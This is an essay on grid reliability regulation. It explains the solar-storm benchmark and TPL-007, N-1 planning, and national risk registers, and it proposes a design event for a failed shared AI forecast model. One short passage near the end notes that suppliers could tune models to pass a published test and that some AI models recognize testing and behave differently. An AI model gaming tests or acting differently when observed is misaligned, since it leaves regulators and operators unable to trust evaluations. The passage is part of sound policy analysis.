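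## Does any law require planning for a catastrophe that has not happened?

Companies that run the North American grid must plan for a solar storm that is probably more severe than any that has hit the modern grid. They have to model what it would do to their equipment and fix the weaknesses they find. No law requires anyone to do the same for an AI failure. Governments have begun to include AI in national risk assessments, but these mostly describe the danger in general terms and give operators nothing specific to prepare for.

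### Why regulators acted on solar storms

When the sun ejects a burst of charged particles toward the Earth, the burst arrives 17 to 96 hours later and disturbs the planet's magnetic field. The disturbance creates an electric field along the ground, which drives current through long power lines and the transformers at their ends. Engineers design these transformers for alternating current, so the nearly steady current from a solar storm can overheat them. The current also makes the grid's voltage harder to maintain, which can cause a blackout.

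*A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (Verma, Bor and colleagues, 2026) describes how a geomagnetic storm in March 1989 collapsed the Hydro-Québec grid in about ninety seconds. Over six million people lost power for about nine hours. The Carrington storm of 1859 predated modern power grids, but it disrupted telegraph networks worldwide, and operators reported sparks from their equipment.

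In May 2013, FERC ordered NERC to write mandatory standards on solar storms. FERC's *Reliability Standards for Geomagnetic Disturbances* (2013) acknowledges that experts disagreed about the worst case. NERC's study predicted voltage collapse, while a study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that a severe storm could permanently damage transformers. Some people in the industry thought it was too early for binding rules. FERC decided it didn't have to settle the argument, because even the milder outcome, a widespread blackout without lasting damage, was bad enough to justify action.

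The same reasoning could apply to AI. Experts disagree about how badly AI might fail in a control room, but a regulator could act on a failure that most of them consider plausible, such as a wrong forecast that leaves several grids short of power on the same night.

FERC also said that a company that found a serious weakness could not choose the cheapest response, a plan with only operating procedures or better training. In return, companies would not have to study any storm more severe than the one NERC chose.

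### Choosing the size of the storm

An auditor can't check whether a company is ready for "a bad storm," so NERC had to define a specific storm. Engineers call this a design event, a specified extreme event that a system must be able to withstand or that its owner must at least assess.

NERC's *Benchmark Geomagnetic Disturbance Event Description* (2016) explains that nobody has the measurements needed to calculate the electric fields in the worst case, the storm of 1859, and that good records of any storm before the 1980s are scarce. The drafters instead used readings from northern Europe between 1993 and 2013. They averaged the fields over squares about 500 kilometers wide, because a regional blackout depends more on conditions across the region than on a peak in one spot. They then extrapolated from those 21 years of data to estimate a once-in-a-century storm.

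Their preferred statistical model gave a best estimate of about 3.7 volts per kilometer for the electric field, with an upper limit of 5.77 at 95 percent confidence. NERC set the benchmark at 8, which left a margin for error. To represent how the storm changes from minute to minute, NERC scaled up a recording of the 1989 storm from Ottawa.

The figure of 8 applies at 60 degrees geomagnetic latitude, which is latitude measured from the magnetic poles, and on ground like Québec's. Other regions adjust it with this formula:

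E = 8 × α × β

E is the peak electric field in volts per kilometer. The factor α accounts for latitude, because storms are generally weaker farther from the magnetic poles. The factor β accounts for the ground, which produces a stronger field where it conducts electricity poorly. Companies can look up β in a table, where it ranges from 0.21 to 1.17, and calculate α from the geomagnetic latitude L:

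α = 0.001 × e^(0.115 × L), with a minimum of 0.1 and a maximum of 1

For a grid at 50 degrees, roughly the geomagnetic latitude of Philadelphia, the exponent is 0.115 × 50, or 5.75, so α is about 0.31. If β is 0.8, the field is 8 × 0.31 × 0.8, or about 2 volts per kilometer. At 60 degrees, on the same kind of ground, the field would be 6.4 volts per kilometer.

Two volts per kilometer adds up to 400 volts along a 200-kilometer line. This is tiny compared with the line's normal operating voltage of hundreds of thousands of volts, but transformers can tolerate only a limited amount of direct current. Love and Bedrosian (2018), in *Extreme-event geoelectric hazard maps*, put the field in Québec during the 1989 storm at the same 2 volts per kilometer. The grid in the example would not necessarily collapse, because grids differ in their transformers and the length of their lines, so each company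 has to model its own.

### What grid companies must check and fix

The current version of the standard, NERC's *Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events*, is usually known by its number, TPL-007. It covers the parts of the grid with large transformers, above 200 kilovolts. The work proceeds in four steps:

1. At least every five years, planners model the storm's effect on their grid at times of high and low demand.
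2. If the current in a transformer would reach 75 amperes per phase, its owner has two years to study whether it would overheat.
3. Planners check whether the grid would get through the storm without voltage collapse or cascading failure. They may count on cutting off some customers to achieve this, but should keep such cuts to a minimum.
4. If the grid would fail, they write a corrective plan within a year. They then have two years to change procedures and four years to install equipment, unless they get an extension.

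Planners must also send their results to neighboring planners and to the regional reliability coordinator. A similar duty would have helped the operators in the shared grid forecast case, because none of them had reason to ask who supplied the others' forecasts.

The last requirements did not take effect until January 1, 2024, more than ten years after FERC's order, according to Archer's *Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events* (2024). Archer, a consultancy, wrote that July that auditors had not yet examined any of its clients under the standard. Huey reports in *Transmission System Planned Performance For Geomagnetic Disturbance Events* that the standard became a focus for compliance staff in 2025. It is too early to know how much equipment the standard has led companies to change.

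### The argument over the benchmark

Critics disputed the figure of 8 volts per kilometer from the start. FERC's *Reliability Standard for Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events* (2016) summarizes their objections. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory had analyzed the same European data without averaging it over large areas, and their estimates ranged from 8.4 to 16.6, with a mean of 13.2. An earlier NERC report had used 20. The Foundation for Resilient Societies, an advocacy group, said NERC should have used measurements from the United States and Canada. The consultant John Kappenman said NERC's model predicted smaller currents than instruments had recorded in past storms.

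Trade associations that sided with NERC replied that the highest fields affect only small areas and weaken quickly with distance. They argued that if companies had to assume a local peak across an entire region, customers might pay for protection that did little for reliability. A commenter named Roodman thought the benchmark was suitably cautious for most of the country, but wanted companies to simulate many different storms because so much about them was uncertain.

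FERC approved the benchmark and ordered NERC to stop relying only on averaged data. In January 2017 it denied requests to reconsider, finding that NERC had an adequate technical basis, according to Balch & Bingham's *FERC Issues Order Denying Rehearing of Order No. 830* (2017). NERC then added a second storm with a local peak of 12 volts per kilometer, which would raise the field in the worked example from about 2 to about 3 volts per kilometer if the ground factor stayed the same. FERC's *Geomagnetic Disturbance Reliability Standard* (2018) required companies to also fix the weaknesses they find when they test against this second storm.

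That may still be too low. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2020) found that in the most severe storms, fields between 50 and 55 degrees could be at least double what NERC's latitude factor implies, which would raise the example to 4 volts per kilometer or more. The finding is based on only nine very strong storms, and the laboratory still recommended adopting NERC's factor and refining it later.

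The ground also varies much more than a table of regional averages can show. *Geoelectric hazard maps for the Mid-Atlantic United States* (Love, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) estimated once-a-century geoelectric fields from 0.04 volts per kilometer at a site in southern Pennsylvania to 24.29 at one in central Virginia. Even with the highest ground factor in its table, NERC's formula gives only about 2 volts per kilometer at central Virginia's latitude. A peak at one site isn't directly comparable with a regional average, but it matters a good deal to the owner of a nearby transformer.

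Despite these problems, publishing a number was probably better than waiting for a perfect one, because critics could say exactly what was wrong with it and FERC could order a second, higher figure. Scientists can also check their models whenever a large storm arrives. *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025) reports that the modeled currents at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large federal power company, matched the measured ones fairly well, with a correlation above 0.8.

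Grid planners now have a second such rule, for extreme heat and cold. FERC ordered it in June 2023 (Kang, 2025, *NERC Reliability Standard TPL-008-1*), and it began to take effect in April 2026. Its test conditions come from major past heat waves and cold spells (Sanchez, 2025). The rule would make planners consider the weather in the shared grid forecast case. But it tests whether the transmission network can cope with that weather, and even a network in perfect condition is little help if too few power plants are running.

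### Surviving the loss of any one element

Grid planners have long followed a simpler rule, known as N-1. A grid with N elements, such as lines, generators and transformers, must keep working after losing any one of them. When a major line fails, for example, the remaining lines have to carry its power without overloading. The rule is part of NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*. According to Texas RE (2024), which oversees compliance in Texas, the standard's current version also covers some single points of failure in the protective equipment that disconnects faulty lines.

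N-1 looks well suited to AI because planners don't have to estimate how likely a failure is or explain what might cause it. They assume that one element has failed and check what happens next.

A shared AI model probably isn't an element. NERC's glossary defines an element as an electrical device with terminals that connect to other electrical devices, which describes a transformer but not a forecast. The rule is also written for parts that have stopped working, while the model in the shared grid forecast case keeps running and gives wrong answers. Each planner studies its own area, so even a planner that treated the model as an element might not consider that neighboring areas would lose it at the same time.

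The planning standard also requires studies of some extreme events, such as the loss of two power stations, and lists a successful cyber attack as one possible cause. If a study predicts a cascading failure, planners have to evaluate ways of preventing it, but they don't have to carry any of them out. A planner could choose to study an AI failure as one of these extreme events. Few are likely to, because planners don't usually model even a coordinated cyber attack, according to a NERC white paper described by Utility Dive.

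NERC could extend the idea by treating any software that several operators depend on as a single element. Each operator would then have to show that it could manage if the software became unavailable or made serious errors, without relying on help from other operators that use it. This would be easy to write into a standard but harder to apply, because someone would first have to find out which operators use which software.

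### National plans for catastrophe

Congress addressed unprecedented disasters more broadly in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, passed as part of a defense bill. The act directed the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to assess threats that could severely harm civilization worldwide or cause human extinction. Its examples include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies.

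The word "accidental" clearly covers an AI malfunction, which is unusual in American law on catastrophes. But the harm has to be global, so a winter blackout across three grids could kill hundreds of people and still fall far short.

RAND, a research organization, carried out the assessment for the department and published it in October 2024. The assessment covered AI and five other hazards. RAND concluded that AI could destabilize critical infrastructure and other systems, and could make dangers such as pandemics worse. It had no firm basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. An assessment like this can help Congress decide which dangers deserve attention, but a grid operator can't use it to decide how large a forecasting error to prepare for.

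Besides research, the act required a strategy for meeting people's basic needs in a catastrophe and an exercise to test that strategy. An exercise built around an AI failure would have been a natural next step, but the administration changed less than three months after RAND's report, and federal policy turned toward the states.

President Trump's Executive Order 14239 of March 2025 called for a review of the all-hazards approach and for state and local governments to take more responsibility for preparedness. It gave officials 240 days to draw up a National Risk Register that would quantify "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure. An accidental AI failure is neither natural nor malign, so a literal reading of the order would leave it out of the register. The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that the policy documents meant to carry out the order were still not available.

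A state that already regulates water utilities could require them to prepare for a specified dosing failure without waiting for Congress, but states have much less control over a high-voltage grid that crosses their borders.

California has gone further than most. Law360's *Calif. Unveils Novel AI Cyber Defense Plan For Critical Assets* reports that in 2026 the governor announced a program to help state agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators use AI against cyber threats and prepare for incidents that new AI technologies make worse. The program is mainly about defense against attackers, but some of the preparation could also help in an accident, particularly if it includes working without the affected computers.

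The federal government also has a plan for each infrastructure sector, though most of the published ones date from around 2015. A June 2026 bill from Senator Mark Warner deals with updating them. New plans would be a good place to name a specific AI failure for each sector to prepare for, but the plans guide voluntary cooperation and wouldn't by themselves bind any company.

### Risk assessments in Europe and Britain

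European governments have a firmer duty to think ahead. The CER Directive requires their national risk assessments to cover accidents as well as attacks, and they must report the types of risk they find to the European Commission. But the directive sets no minimum severity, so one country could assess an hour-long forecasting error at one company while its neighbor leaves forecasting out altogether. Critical entities must take the national assessment into account in their own, so a weak national assessment could affect the plans of every critical entity in the country.

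Britain's National Risk Register describes a reasonable worst-case scenario for each sudden danger and gives a rough estimate of likelihood and impact. One scenario is a failure of the entire national electricity transmission system, in which everyone without a backup generator loses power at once and full restoration takes days. Emergency planners can use this scenario whatever causes the blackout.

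The register has treated AI differently. The 2023 edition classed it as a chronic risk, meaning one that builds up over a long period, and the government published a separate analysis of such risks in 2025. That classification suits the gradual spread of AI-generated misinformation better than it suits an AI agent that takes down a telecom network in four minutes. The blackout scenario covers some of the same harm, but a planner who relies on it could miss problems particular to AI, such as staff losing the software they would normally use to restore power.

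The register itself also does not impose any duties on operators. Adding an AI failure to it as a sudden danger with its own worst-case scenario would be fairly easy, and regulators could then ask the companies they supervise how they would respond to one.

### A design event for the shared forecast

A rule modeled on TPL-007 would have to describe the AI failure precisely enough for an auditor to check a company's preparations. For the shared grid forecast case, a draft might look like this:

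| Part of the event | Draft requirement |
|---|---|
| Failure | The next-day forecast is 13 percent below actual demand during the coldest weather on record, and the model gives no warning |
| Duration | Staff notice the error late on the first afternoon, and the cold lasts three days |
| Geographic spread | Every operator that uses the model has the same error, so none can sell power to another |
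| Loss of the hosted model | The supplier takes the model offline that evening and needs 72 hours to restore it |
| Proof of manual operation | Once a year, staff forecast demand and schedule power plants for a full day without the model, while an auditor observes |
| Required result | No cascading failure; any power cuts rotate among customers, and hospitals and waterworks keep their supply |

The 13 percent is roughly how far the Texas grid operator's extreme planning case fell below the demand it later estimated for the February 2021 storm. That case covered a whole season. Next-day forecasts are normally much more accurate, so a 13 percent error in one would be severe but not absurd.

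An operator could then calculate its shortage in megawatts:

S = f × D − R − I

D is actual demand, f is the fraction by which the forecast falls short, R is the operator's reserves, and I is the power it can import. Suppose demand is 40,000 megawatts and reserves are 2,500. The forecast is too low by 0.13 × 40,000, or 5,200 megawatts. An operator that can import 3,000 megawatts has enough, with 300 to spare. If its neighbors have made the same mistake, I is zero and the operator is 2,700 megawatts short, about 7 percent of demand. These figures are invented, but they show why the event's definition has to include geographic spread, since each of the three operators would pass if tested alone.

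An operator that failed the test would write a corrective plan, as it must for solar storms. It could keep larger reserves, or pay big customers to cut their use in an emergency. A second forecast from a different kind of model would probably cost the least, but staff would need instructions for when the two forecasts differed.

Losing the model matters because staff would reasonably stop trusting it after the first evening. They would then have to plan the second and third days by older methods, which would be a serious problem at that point if nobody remembered them.

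For the water dosing case, the design event could be much shorter, such as "the controller runs the chemical pump at full speed all night." A utility would pass without analyzing the AI if its pump was too small to make the water dangerous.

### Why AI is harder to plan for than the sun

NERC could use 21 years of readings to estimate a once-a-century solar storm because the sun has behaved in much the same way for as long as anyone has measured it. No comparable record exists of AI failures in control rooms, and a record from 2026 might not be much use in 2030 because most of the models in it would have been replaced. The beta-factor calculation for shared forecasts has the same weakness, since nobody has measured β.

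AI also changes faster than standards do. TPL-007 took over a decade to come fully into force, while a supplier may update a hosted model every few weeks. A rule about a particular model's faults would be out of date before anyone had to comply with it.

Finally, AI systems and their suppliers can react to preparations for a catastrophe, while a solar storm can't. If a regulator published a record cold spell as a test, suppliers would train their models to forecast that cold spell well, and operators might learn little about how the models would handle the next one. Software that trades electricity could react to an operator's emergency measures and make a shortage worse. Some AI models can also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently.

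These are good reasons to distrust any estimate of how often AI will fail. They are weaker objections to a design event that assumes the model is wrong or missing, as N-1 assumes the loss of a power line. Regulators would find it harder to decide how severe the assumed failure should be. If they pick a mild one, companies may prepare for nothing worse, but a very severe one could force companies to pay for reserves they never use. Regulators would also have to revise the event every few years, probably more often than they do for solar storms.

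The damage from a severe solar storm can't be estimated precisely either. Verma and colleagues estimate that a once-in-a-century storm would cost Virginia $145.5 million a day, but their model covers only overheated transformers. It leaves out voltage collapse and cascading failure, which TPL-007 is mainly meant to prevent. FERC required companies to prepare without waiting for that research.

### Drills and stress tests

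Bank regulators already use stress tests, in which they describe a severe recession and ask whether each bank could survive it. They don't have to say how likely the recession is. Energy regulators could do the same with an AI failure. Because they would see all the answers together, they could also notice if three grid operators each planned to buy spare power from the other two.

A stress test on paper covers only the dependencies that people know about, and some utilities may discover the rest only by switching something off. In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, began a 100-day project to help small operators of essential services cope with AI-related cyber threats. The institute's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026) raises the idea of a "Day Without Internet," on which an operator practices working by hand. The project has not yet published its findings.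 It focuses mostly on attackers, but the same drill would prepare a utility for an ordinary outage of a hosted AI model.

An operator that knows the date of a drill can bring in its most experienced staff and will probably choose a mild day, so a good result is weak evidence of how it would perform on a night of record cold with half the team stuck at home. Running a large grid on an untested manual forecast in such weather would be reckless, but staff could prepare one while the model keeps running and compare the two afterward. Doing this on several unannounced days each winter would show the operator how accurate its staff's forecasts are and how long they take.

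A drill at one utility also can't show what happens when every utility loses the model at once. To test that, the supplier would have to withdraw the model from all its utility customers for a few hours on an agreed day, with the option of restoring it immediately. As operators called each other for help, they would learn how many of them had the same backup plan.
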